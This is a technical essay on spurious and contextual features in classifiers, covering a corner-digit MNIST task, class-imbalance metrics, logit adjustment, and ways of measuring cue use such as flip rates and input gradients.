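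When the 2 had no effect, it became harder to detect as its correlation with the label weakened. Under the exclusive-or rule, it remained easy to detect at every correlation strength, even when it was independent of the label. A network can therefore retain a strictly contextual cue if the cue matters often enough in training. The experiment did not include a cue that rarely mattered, so it does not show whether the same network would retain one.

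They repeated the measurement on MNLI with four methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Subsampling discards examples to balance the data, while the others change how much each example or group counts in training. The table gives a compression score, which is higher when a feature is easier to extract from the representation.

| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
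| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

None of the methods made overlap or negation harder to extract. Three of them made "!!" harder to extract, but debiased focal loss did not. Even after subsampling, "!!" remained easier to extract than the other two features. The evidence is therefore about how extractability changes with training, and a high extractability score alone does not show that a feature is necessary.

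### Is every single-feature correlation spurious?

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Authors instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or caused social harm.

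In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defended a much stricter standard, arguing that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. In what they call a competency problem, each label is equally likely given any one word. If the labels are also equally common, no word is primary in Turney's sense, and only combinations of words carry information about the label.

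Their main example is the word "amazing", which usually appears in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its effect and does not judge the review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels. They object to it in tests of language understanding because it lets a machine succeed without working out what the words mean together.

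They also showed why such correlations are hard to avoid. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the people collecting the data have probability r of rejecting any negative example that contains it. Of the remaining examples that contain the word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) are positive, or about 56% when r is 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change that fraction and only makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect.

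Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this standard treats very different correlations alike. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with praise in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

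He made the argument exact with a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. A parameter α links the food to the sentiment, so that a share (1 + α)/2 of the pizza reviews is positive, or 80% when α is 0.6. The word "pizza" is therefore informative, but changing it has no effect because the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. In another setting, "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. No single word then indicates the sentiment, yet changing either the verb or the adjective reverses it. This setting is the exclusive-or table with equal shares.

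A feature that correlates with the label is thus not necessarily spurious, and a classifier may need a feature that does not correlate with the label. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Joshi and colleagues agree that the label should depend on a feature with a high probability of necessity (PN), and argue that a model errs when it uses the feature but ignores its context.

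Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question the standard on different grounds. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". The argument against relying on single words therefore applies to pairs too. But balancing every pair in an exclusive-or dataset like this one means adding examples with the opposite labels until nothing is left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful point exists between too little balancing and too much.

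The corner-digit task cannot meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues, because classes 10 to 14 occur only in images with a corner digit. Their claim concerns language, and they admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. Still, applying the standard to images would be a problem in this task, because removing every correlation between the corner and the class would also remove the rule the network is supposed to learn.

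Researchers still try to remove shortcuts such as negation and word overlap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, such as the word "never", and to edit examples to remove each pattern without changing the relation between the two sentences. If the edit lowered a classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern, they counted the pattern as one the classifier exploits. They confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa.

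This result is compatible with a high PN for negation because the two studies made different edits. Joshi and colleagues replaced the word with whatever fitted the gap, which usually changed the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for another way to express the same meaning, so their test detects reliance on the word beyond what it contributes to the sentence's meaning. No such edit exists for a corner digit beside a 3, so this kind of test cannot reveal under-reliance there.

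### A variable that tracks the label in opposite directions

The definitions give different results on a dataset from *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026). Phua trained a network to find logical rules in small tables of yes-or-no variables. Each training table has 24 to 48 examples and 6 to 12 variables, from which a randomly chosen rule computes the label. Phua then added three spurious variables that the rule does not use. In the first half of the examples, each spurious variable is 1 with probability 0.3 if the label is 1 and 0.7 if the label is 0. In the second half, which is treated as a second environment, these probabilities are swapped. Phua then shuffled the examples, which hides the environment each one came from.

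Across the two environments combined, a spurious variable is 1 with probability (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5 for either label, so it is not primary. Combining it with the other columns does not help predict the label either, because the variables in the rule carry no information about the environment and the spurious variables have the same joint distribution for both labels. For example, two of them are both 1 with probability (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29 whatever the label. Each spurious variable is therefore irrelevant by the definitions of John and colleagues and of Turney.

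Adding a column for the environment to the same examples changes how a spurious variable is classified. When the variable is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7 in the second environment and 0.3 in the first, if the two labels are equally common. The variable becomes weakly relevant and contextual, and the environment, variable and label form a noisy exclusive-or table.

The extra column does not change PN or PS. The rule never uses the spurious variables, so flipping one does not change the label, and both probabilities are zero wherever they are defined. This matches the judgement that a classifier should ignore these variables. However, computing PN and PS requires knowing the rule or relabelling altered examples.

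Strong relevance can also distinguish Phua's variables from a genuine exclusive-or cue. The variables in the rule determine the label completely, so a spurious variable adds no information to them, even when the environment is known, whereas a genuine cue does add information to the other variables. But if the table lacks one of the variables in the rule, a spurious variable can also become strongly relevant, because it can supply some of the missing information. A tester can seldom rule this out for photographs, because nobody can list every core feature.

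Phua writes that simple selection by correlation cannot distinguish these spurious variables from causal ones. That is true when a causal variable is itself uncorrelated with the label, as in an exclusive-or rule. In other cases, selection by correlation should reject the spurious variables on average, since their overall correlation with the label is zero, but it is less reliable on a single table. With 24 examples, 12 for each label, the share of 1s typically differs between the labels by about 0.2 by chance, so a variable that is irrelevant by design can still look informative.

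## Rare classes in training, equal classes in the test

Correlations in a sample can mislead a tester who does not know the rule behind the labels. Whoever builds the corner-digit task knows the rule but still has to decide how common each class should be. Kim and colleagues made classes 10 to 14 rare in training but gave all 15 classes equal shares of the test set, about 1,000 images each.

Because some classes are rare in training, learning to use the corner digit barely lowers the training loss, which is the condition under study. Making the classes equally common in the test makes it easy to detect when a network has missed this cue. A network that does well on data like the training set but badly on the balanced test has probably failed to learn something that mattered little in training. The balanced score does not predict how often the network would be wrong in use, because that would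 require a test set with the class proportions found in use.

### Imbalance ratio and balanced accuracy

The imbalance ratio ρ is the size of the largest training class divided by the size of the smallest, here 5,000/50 = 100. Cheng, Mai and Lin (2023) describe two standard ways to build a dataset with a chosen ratio. In step imbalance, a fraction μ of the K classes is small, and every other class is ρ times as large. In long-tailed imbalance, each class is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, ρ^(1/(K−1)).

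The corner-digit task has step imbalance, with K = 15, μ = 1/3 and ρ = 100. In a long-tailed version with the same ratio, class sizes would fall gradually from 5,000 to about 3,600, then about 2,590, and so on down to 50. The corner digit would then be decisive more often for some central digits than for others, which would make the results harder to interpret.

Large classes dominate ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies:

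balanced accuracy = (1/K) × Σ p(correct label | class y), summed over the K classes.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on a balanced test set. On any other test set, a tester can compute balanced accuracy by weighting the images so that every class counts equally, according to scikit-learn's manual page for the Python function `sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score`. But weighting does not add images. A test set of 15,000 images with the training proportions would contain about 15 images of each rare class. An accuracy of 90% measured on 15 images has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point on 1,000 images.

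Balanced accuracy is older than modern image networks. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, cite work from 1998 for the balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2015), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data*, observed that most builders of image recognition datasets avoided class imbalance by collecting similar numbers of images for each class. Khan and colleagues created an imbalance by keeping only 25% of MNIST's even digits and 10% of its odd ones for training, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

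Later work used larger ratios and harder images. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) compared remedies on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019), Cui, Jia and colleagues built long-tailed versions of CIFAR with ratios from 10 to 200. They give a ratio of 500 for iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs.

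In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) formally defined the balanced test distribution as the one produced by choosing a class at random, with equal probabilities, and then drawing an image from that class. They assumed that the images within each class have the same distribution in training and test, so only the class proportions change.

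Kim and colleagues follow this protocol but create their rare classes differently. In long-tailed CIFAR, a rare class is an ordinary category, such as trucks, from which the dataset's builders removed images, and a network may do badly on it for many reasons. In the corner-digit task, a rare class differs from a common one only in the corner digit, so a network that confuses classes 3 and 13 is failing to use that digit.

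### The same errors on two test sets

Suppose a model recognises every central digit but ignores the corners. The table shows how much each group of images contributes to its score.

| Images | Number in training | Share of training set | Share of balanced test | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central 0 to 4, empty corners | 25,000 | 49.75% | 33.3% | all correct |
| Central 0 to 4, corner digit | 250 | 0.50% | 33.3% | all wrong |
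| Central 5 to 9 | 25,000 | 49.75% | 33.3% | all correct |

On data like the training set, the model is correct on 50,000 of 50,250 images, or 99.5%. On the balanced test, it is correct on 10 of 15 classes, or 66.7%. If it learned to label half of the rare-class images correctly without making new mistakes, its score would rise to 99.75% on data like the training set and to 83.3% on the balanced test.

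No model that ignores the corners can beat 66.7% on the balanced test. If such a model labels a share *q* of the images with a central 3 as class 13, its accuracy rises by *q* on class 13 and falls by *q* on class 3, so its mean accuracy stays the same. At *q* = 1 it treats every corner as filled and still scores 66.7%, although it would score only 50.2% on data like the training set. A balanced score clearly above 66.7% shows that the model uses the corners at least some of the time.

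A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model may also misread central digits. For example, a model that scores 80% could be perfect on the common classes and 40% accurate on the rare ones, or 80% accurate on every class. Its ordinary accuracy would be 99.7% in the first case and 80% in the second, so a tester should report ordinary accuracy along with the test score, and preferably the accuracy for each class.

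### The information in the corner

Information theory expresses the same contrast without assuming a particular model. Entropy measures uncertainty about a label in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a label has two possible values with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, its entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An image whose central digit is 3 could belong to class 3 or class 13. In training, the probability that it belongs to class 13 is 50/5,050, or 1/101, so the entropy of the class is about 0.08 bits. In the balanced test, the probability is 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit. The corner determines which of the two classes is correct, so these entropies are also the amounts of information that the corner adds to the central digit.

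The corner adds no information when the central digit is 5 to 9. Central digits 0 to 4 make up 50.2% of the training images and 66.7% of the balanced test images. Averaged over all images, the corner therefore adds 0.04 bits in training and 0.67 bits in the test, almost 17 times as much.

Cross-entropy loss uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit corresponds to a loss of 0.693. A network that used only the class proportions could reach an average training loss of 2.33. If it also identified every central digit but ignored the corners, it would minimise its loss on images with a central 3 by giving class 3 a probability of 100/101 and class 13 a probability of 1/101. Its average training loss would then be 0.028. Learning the central digits therefore accounts for 98.8% of the possible reduction in loss, and learning the corners for the other 1.2%. If the classes were equally common in training,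 the corners would account for 17%.

The remaining loss is only 0.028, and the 250 rare-class images account for 82% of it. The network's loss is about 4.6 on each of these images and about 0.01 on each plain image of 0 to 4. To bring the training loss to zero, the network has to use the corners or memorise the 250 images, and memorising them would not help on new images.

### One best classifier for both sets

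A classifier that is best for one set of class proportions is not always best for another. If two classes can produce the same image, the best guess for ordinary accuracy depends partly on which class is more common. Menon and colleagues show that the best guess for balanced accuracy is the class *y* under which the image *x* is most likely, meaning the one with the largest p(*x* | *y*), regardless of how common each class is.

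On clean corner-digit images the two rules agree. A legible 3 with a small digit in the corner can come only from class 13, however rare that class is. The same classifier therefore scores 100% on both sets, and a network can do well on rare classes without losing accuracy on common ones. A low balanced score means that the network did not learn the rule, not that it sensibly favored the common classes.

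This also limits a common remedy, which is to multiply the loss on each image by 1 divided by its class's share of the training set, so that rare classes count for more. Menon and colleagues note that a network with zero training loss is already optimal under any such weights. Weighting may still change how the network reaches zero loss.

### Correcting for class frequencies

The label of some images is ambiguous, for example when noise makes it unclear whether a faint mark in the corner is a digit. The best guess then depends partly on how common each class is, so a network trained on data where some classes are rare will be biased against those classes on the balanced test, even if it responds to the corner. Logit adjustment corrects for this bias by changing the logits, which are the class scores that enter the softmax function.

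Let π_y be the share of class *y* in training. By Bayes' rule,

p(*y* | *x*) = π_y p(*x* | *y*) / p(*x*).

When the classes are equally common, every class has the same share, so p_bal(*y* | *x*), the probability of class *y* in the balanced test, is proportional to p(*x* | *y*). Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p_bal(*y* | *x*) ∝ p(*y* | *x*) / π_y.

The tester thus divides each predicted probability by the class's share in training and picks the largest result. Since the predicted probabilities are proportional to e raised to the scores f_y(*x*), this is the same as choosing the class with the largest

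f_y(*x*) − log π_y.

Suppose a network gives a blurred image a probability of 0.95 for class 3 and 0.05 for class 13. Class 3 is 100 times as common in training, so dividing each probability by its class's share of the training data and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.16 for class 3 and 0.84 for class 13. The network's original output reflected some evidence for a corner digit, but not enough to outweigh odds of 100 to 1. When a badly written 4 with a corner digit looks like a 9, the same correction removes the 100-to-1 odds in favour of class 9.

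Logit adjustment is a useful control because it requires no retraining. If the network ignores the corners, its best probabilities for a central 3 are 100/101 and 1/101. The correction makes these equal, but balanced accuracy still cannot exceed 66.7%. If the correction raises the score well above 66.7%, the network was already extracting the cue and missed the rare class only because it was rare in training.

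A new training method can also raise balanced accuracy just by making the network predict rare classes more often. To find out whether the method has taught the network more about the cue, a tester should compare it with ordinary training plus logit adjustment. Kim and colleagues' comparison on the corner-digit task does not include this control.

The effect can be large on photographs. On a long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, Menon and colleagues measured a balanced error of 27.2% after ordinary training. Subtracting log π_y reduced it to 22.6%, and multiplying that term by the best value of a constant τ reduced it to 19.1%. The best adjustment thus removed close to a third of the original error without changing the features the network had learned. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it only reduced the error from 61.6% to 57.9%.

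The constant τ is needed because the derivation assumes that the network's outputs match the true probabilities in the training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the calibration assumption. Neural networks often violate it, for instance by being too confident, so the plain correction can be too weak or too strong. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by how well the adjusted probabilities fit held-out data.

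They also describe a version applied during training, which adds τ log π_y to each score inside the loss. The network then learns scores suited to equally frequent classes, and the tester uses them unchanged. Applying the correction again after training would count the class frequencies twice. With τ = 1, this version had a balanced error of 22.3% on the same CIFAR-10 data, close to the 22.6% from adjusting after training.

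Earlier results were less favourable to correcting for class frequencies alone. Khan and colleagues multiplied the terms inside the softmax by class-dependent costs, which has a similar effect. They found that costs set only from the class proportions performed poorly, so they adjusted the costs during training, based on how well the network separated the classes and on its errors on a validation set.

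The derivation also assumes that each class looks the same in training and test. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this can fail for rare classes, because a few training images may not represent the variety in the test. In the corner-digit task, the builder can generate both sets the same way, but 50 images are still a small sample. Kim and colleagues also test on images with noise that was absent from training. This violates the assumption, so logit adjustment is still a useful comparison but is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

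### The validation set contains more rare images than the training set

Developers use a validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each update. Kim and colleagues' validation set has about 15,000 images and roughly the same class proportions as the test set, so it contains about 1,000 images of each rare class, 20 times as many as the training set.

The network is never trained on the validation images, but the choice of settings depends on them. A developer with only 50 images of each rare class could not choose settings this way. A developer who had the extra images could also train on them, and adding the whole validation set to the training set would reduce the imbalance ratio from 100 to less than 6. The experiment therefore shows what a method can do when plenty of rare examples are available for tuning, which is an easier problem than having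 only 50 images of each rare class.

A balanced validation set can also favour one method over another. Kim and colleagues used theirs to choose four settings that exist in their new training method, feature contrastive learning, but not in ordinary cross-entropy training. Each extra setting is another chance to improve accuracy on the rare classes. Logit adjustment can benefit in the same way. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes a method that learns its correction from a balanced validation set. A fair comparison would give each method the same validation images and the same number of trials.

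Validation data with the training proportions, by contrast, contain too few images of rare classes to measure accuracy on them precisely. Khan and colleagues set aside about 5% of their training data for validation. In the corner-digit task, that share would include two or three images of each rare class, about 12 in all, so classifying one image differently would change the measured accuracy on rare classes by 8 percentage points.

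Cross-validation makes better use of the 250 rare images. The tester divides the training data into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring accuracy on it. Each rare image is then used once for validation. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for the rare classes together would be about 2 points. The tester can weight the classes equally when choosing the settings, then train once more on all the data. This takes more computation but needs no additional rare images.

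### A rare class or a rarely decisive cue

In this task, corner digits determine the label only for rare classes. A network may therefore fail on class 13 because corner digits are usually irrelevant, or because class 13 is rare in training. Logit adjustment removes the effect of class frequencies on the final prediction, but not their effect on which features the network learned.

A builder can vary the two conditions separately. To remove the rare classes, the corner digit could move an image into an existing class: a central 0 becomes class 1, a central 1 becomes class 2, and so on, with a central 4 becoming class 0. To make the cue decisive whenever it appears, the builder could leave it off all images of 5 to 9. Combining these choices gives four training sets, each with 250 decisive images:

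| Label of a central 0 to 4 with a corner digit | Corner digit on every 5-to-9 image | No corner digit on 5-to-9 images |
|---|---|---|
| New class, 10 to 14 | Rare classes; cue decisive in 1 of 101 appearances | Rare classes; cue always decisive |
| Existing class, 0 to 4 | Nearly equal classes; cue decisive in 1 of 101 appearances | Nearly equal classes; cue always decisive |

In the bottom row, the classes have either 5,000 or 5,050 images, so logit adjustment changes almost nothing. Balanced accuracy no longer reveals the failure either, because only about 1% of the images in classes 0 to 4 have a corner digit. A model that doesn't use the corner digit would score 99.5% even with classes of equal size. To reveal the failure, the tester has to balance the test set over the central digits and, for 0 to 4, over empty and filled corners. With equal numbers of these 15 combinations, the model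 scores 66.7% again.

If a network fails in the top left cell but succeeds in the bottom left, the rarity of the classes is probably responsible. If it fails in the left column but succeeds in the right, the cause is probably the many irrelevant corner digits. Neither comparison fully isolates one cause. Labelling a clear 3 as class 4 may be harder to learn than giving it a new label. Removing the corner digits from images with central digits 5 to 9 leaves the cue only in images with central digits 0 to 4, which changes what it is correlated with. Training on equal numbers of all the combinations would show whether the network can learn each label rule at all.

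### The ratio and the count

For a given central digit from 0 to 4, the information in the corner depends only on the ratio of common to rare images. It is 1 bit at a ratio of 1, 0.44 bits at 10, 0.08 bits at 100 and 0.01 bits at 1,000. How well a network can learn what distinguishes a class also depends on the number of examples, and a ratio of 100 could mean 5,000 common images and 50 rare ones, or 500 and 5.

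Cao and colleagues derived an upper bound on the test error for each class. If the network separates the class from the others by the same margin, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images in that class, ignoring slowly changing terms. Increasing the count from 50 to 5,000 would then make the bound about ten times smaller, though the error itself may not fall by the same factor. The bound also doesn't account for features that classes share. A network can learn the shape of a 3 from class 3, and the look of a small digit from images of 5 to 9, before it has to combine them for class 13.

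Cui and colleagues give another reason to separate ratio from count. Additional images of a class increasingly resemble ones already in the dataset, so they estimate the effective number of *n* images as

E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

and N is the number of distinct prototypes in the class. If N is 1,000, then 5,000 images count as about 993 and 50 images count as about 49, an effective ratio of 20. With 500 and 5 images, the effective ratio is 79, although the ordinary ratio is 100 in both cases. The value of N is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many distinct prototypes a class of handwritten digits has.

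The grid below gives the imbalance ratio for different counts. As in the original task, classes 0 to 9 are common and classes 10 to 14 are rare.

| Images per common class | 5 images per rare class | 50 images per rare class | 500 images per rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | not used |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Within a column, the ratio changes while the rare count stays the same. Along a diagonal from top left to bottom right, both counts change while the ratio stays the same. The ratio matters more if accuracy on the rare classes varies mainly within columns, and the number of examples matters more if accuracy varies mainly along the diagonals.

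With 50 images per common class, a network may misread many central digits, so the tester should also record how often the network reads the central digit correctly, whether or not it notices the corner. With 5 images per rare class, results will depend heavily on which images the builder picks, so each cell of the grid needs several random draws. Those 5 images are also too few for useful validation, so it would be better to fix the settings in advance for the whole grid.

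Training time is harder to hold constant. The dataset with 500 common and 5 rare images per class is a tenth the size of the original, so the network gets a tenth as many updates from the same number of passes. Matching the number of updates means repeating each rare image ten times as often, which makes memorisation more likely. A tester could run the grid both ways and check whether the pattern is the same.

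## Measuring whether the model uses the cue

A balanced accuracy above 66.7% shows that a network uses the corner digit on some images, but not whether it does so in the right contexts. To find out, a tester can count the errors in each class, or change the corner digit and see whether the prediction changes. A tester with access to the network's internal calculations can also compute how strongly the network responds to each pixel, or apply an explanation method that highlights the parts of an image the method rates as important.

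### Per-class accuracy and the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Each cell contains the number of test images with that combination, and the share of a row in the correct column is the accuracy for that class. The matrix for the corner-digit task has 225 cells, but only a few are directly relevant to the cue. If the network labels an image of class 14 as class 4, that suggests under-reliance on the cue. If it labels an image of class 9 as class 14, that suggests over-reliance, because the network may have treated an irrelevant corner digit as decisive.

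Suppose a network labels 600 of 1,000 images of class 14 correctly, 300 as class 4 and 100 as class 9. Its accuracy on the class is 60%, and the 300 images labeled as class 4, three quarters of its errors, look like under-reliance. The other 100 errors could come from the misleading correlation or from misread central digits. If the network labels only 10 of 1,000 plain 4s as 9, the corner digit probably contributed to most of those 100 errors.

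Per-class accuracy can still miss reliance on a shortcut that seldom causes errors. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a case where relying on a shortcut barely affected accuracy.

Kim and colleagues report only accuracy averaged over all 15 classes for the corner-digit task. They do not report the accuracy for each class or the share of predictions that change when the corner digit changes, so their results do not show which errors their networks made.

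### Adding, erasing and swapping the corner digit

In an intervention, the tester changes the cue, leaves the rest of the image alone and compares the network's predictions before and after the change. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. Both versions of an image have the same central digit, so differences in handwriting cannot explain a flip.

When the tester erases the corner digit, the correct flip rate equals the corner digit's probability of necessity, which is 100% when the central digit is 0 to 4 and 0% when it is 5 to 9.

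The table shows how erasing the corner digit affects the predictions of four imagined models. The first ignores the corners. The second puts every image with a filled corner in classes 10 to 14, so it labels a 9 with a corner digit as 14. The third treats a filled corner as evidence for classes 5 to 9 and an empty one as evidence for 0 to 4, so it mistakes a 4 with a filled corner for a 9 and a 9 with an empty corner for a 4. The fourth follows the label rule.

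| Model | Labels for a central 4, before and after | Labels for a central 9, before and after | Flip rate, 0 to 4 | Flip rate, 5 to 9 | Both labels correct, 0 to 4 | Both labels correct, 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | 4, 4 | 9, 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses it in every context | 14, 4 | 14, 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Takes it as evidence for 5 to 9 | 9, 4 | 9, 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
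| Correct | 14, 4 | 9, 9 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If every test image of 5 to 9 has a corner digit, the first three models all have a balanced accuracy of 66.7%. Per-class accuracy identifies the second model, which fails on classes 5 to 9, but doesn't distinguish the first from the third, which both fail on exactly classes 10 to 14. Flip rates distinguish the first from the third but not the second from the third. The share of pairs with both labels correct distinguishes all four. A tester who measured only the flip rate for central digits 0 to 4 would give the third model a perfect score, although that model gets every rare class wrong.

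Adding a corner digit to a plain image makes the same comparison in reverse. Swapping a small 8 for a small 1 would give all four models a flip rate of 0%, so it cannot replace erasing the digit.

Real networks will fall between these extremes. With about 5,000 test images in the rare classes, the standard error of a flip rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. The correct model's flip rates are the target, much as Hermann and colleagues score a network's reliance against an ideal classifier's.

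An intervention is hard to interpret if it produces an image unlike anything in the training set. Erasing the corner digit beside a 4 gives an ordinary plain 4. But if every training image of a 9 had a corner digit, a plain 9 is new to the network, and the prediction could flip because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the network learned to use the corner digit. Including some plain images of 5 to 9 in the training set would remove most of this doubt.

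The problem is worse in photographs, where deleting an object leaves a hole. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) calls deletion suspect for this reason and instead fills the region with pixels from a paired source image. Anyone who adds a small digit to the corner of an image already has a paired source, the original image without the digit.

### Two test sets that disagree about one feature

Changing a cue that sometimes matters should change some predictions, so a changed prediction alone does not show that a model ignores the context. A tester can also keep the cue and change the context so that the correct label changes. In the corner-digit task, for example, replacing a central 4 with a 9 while keeping the small 8 beside it should change the label from 14 to 9. Every central digit is common in training, so the new context adds little difficulty.

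Changing the context of a word or phrase usually introduces something else that the model has to understand. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this problem using word overlap between sentences. They trained language models on MNLI and tested them on high-overlap sentence pairs from MNLI itself and from HANS, a test set built to detect models that treat overlap as proof that the first sentence implies the second.

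On pairs where the first sentence did not imply the second, RoBERTa-large was correct 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. BERT-base, an older model, scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs. A tester would conclude that RoBERTa-large relies heavily on overlap if they used only HANS, but hardly at all if they used only the MNLI pairs.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the other features in each set. HANS requires a model to understand passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", and adverbs such as "probably", both of which are rare in this role in MNLI. An error on HANS can therefore come from unfamiliar grammar or from reliance on overlap. The MNLI score may be too favourable, because its test pairs come from the same collection as the training data and probably share its other regularities.

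### Contextual utility and contextual sensitivity

Instead of changing the whole cue, a tester can calculate how the network would respond to a tiny change in one pixel. Kim and colleagues define two such measures. Contextual utility describes the effect on the loss, and contextual sensitivity describes the effect on the network's internal representation. For an image *x* with label *y*, the utility *u* and sensitivity *s* of pixel *j* are

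u = |∂ℓ(y, f(x)) / ∂x_j|

s = ‖∂φ(x) / ∂x_j‖.

Here ℓ is the loss, f(x) the network's predicted probabilities and φ(x) the representation in its next-to-last layer. The double bars denote the length of a vector. Words cannot change by a tiny amount, so for text Kim and colleagues remove the word and measure the difference:

u = |ℓ(y, f(x)) − ℓ(y, f(x without j))|

s = ‖φ(x) − φ(x without j)‖.

Both measures are contextual because the tester calculates them separately for each example. The same corner pixel can have high utility in an image of a 3 and low utility in an image of a 7.

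With cross-entropy loss, ℓ is minus the logarithm of p_y, the probability the network gives to the correct class. The derivative of a logarithm then gives

u = |∂p_y / ∂x_j| / p_y.

Utility is thus the sensitivity of the correct class's probability divided by that probability. Suppose an image belongs to class 13, the only plausible alternative is class 3, and brightening a corner pixel raises the score of class 13 relative to class 3 at a rate of 2. If p is the probability of class 13, its derivative is 2 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.0198 whether p is 0.99 or 0.01. Dividing by p gives a utility of 0.02 when the network is confidently right (p = 0.99) and 1.98 when it is confidently wrong (p = 0.01).

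This is why utility tends to be large when the network makes a mistake. The formula does not support the stronger claim by Kim and colleagues that utility will then be large regardless of the correct class's sensitivity. If a pixel has no effect on the network's output, the derivative is zero, so the utility is zero however wrong the prediction is. For a network that has not learned to use the corner digit at all, the digit's utility is zero both beside a 3, where the digit matters, and beside a 7, where it does not.

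A utility close to zero can also mean that the network has learned the cue well. Once the network classifies images of class 13 with near certainty, small changes in the corner barely affect the loss. Kim and colleagues report that utility values become very small late in training. Ranking the pixels within one image is therefore safer than comparing utility across networks or training stages.

They illustrate the measure by averaging it over one batch of corner-digit images, grouped by central digit. The corner pixels have high utility for 0 to 4 and low utility for 5 to 9, as the label rule requires. Some of this difference may come from errors on the rare classes, since errors raise utility.

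Sensitivity does not depend on the label or the loss, so it does not shrink just because the network is confident. But a change in the representation may not change the prediction, because the last layer may discard it. The scale of the representation is also arbitrary. Multiplying the representation by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten would leave the predictions the same but make every sensitivity ten times as large.

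### The true label in the example and in the formula

Kim and colleagues introduce utility with an example that does not match their formula. They imagine removing a word from a sentence, which can change the model's prediction, the true label or both. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If the prediction and the true label change together, the loss stays the same and the word has no utility. If only the true label changes, the prediction becomes wrong and the word has high utility.

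However, the formula uses the original label *y* for both versions. The table compares the two for a model whose first prediction is correct. In the last row, the new prediction matches the new label.

| Does the prediction change? | Does the true label change? | Utility in the example | Utility by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |

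The two versions give different results whenever the true label changes, which is when a rarely informative feature matters. If a tester adds a corner digit to a plain 3 and the model still predicts 3, the utility is 1 according to the example and 0 according to the formula. If the model correctly changes its prediction to 13, the values are reversed.

In these cases, the example's version measures whether the model's prediction fails to change with the label, while the formula measures whether the prediction depends on the feature. The formula is easier to apply because it doesn't require the new label. But the maker of a synthetic dataset knows the new label and can calculate both.

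### When gradients highlight the wrong place

Testers often display the size of these derivatives, called input gradients, as a map of the pixels that matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli checked such maps on a dataset called BlockMNIST in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Each image has two blocks stacked in random order, one with the digit that determines the class and one with a square pattern that carries no information about the class.

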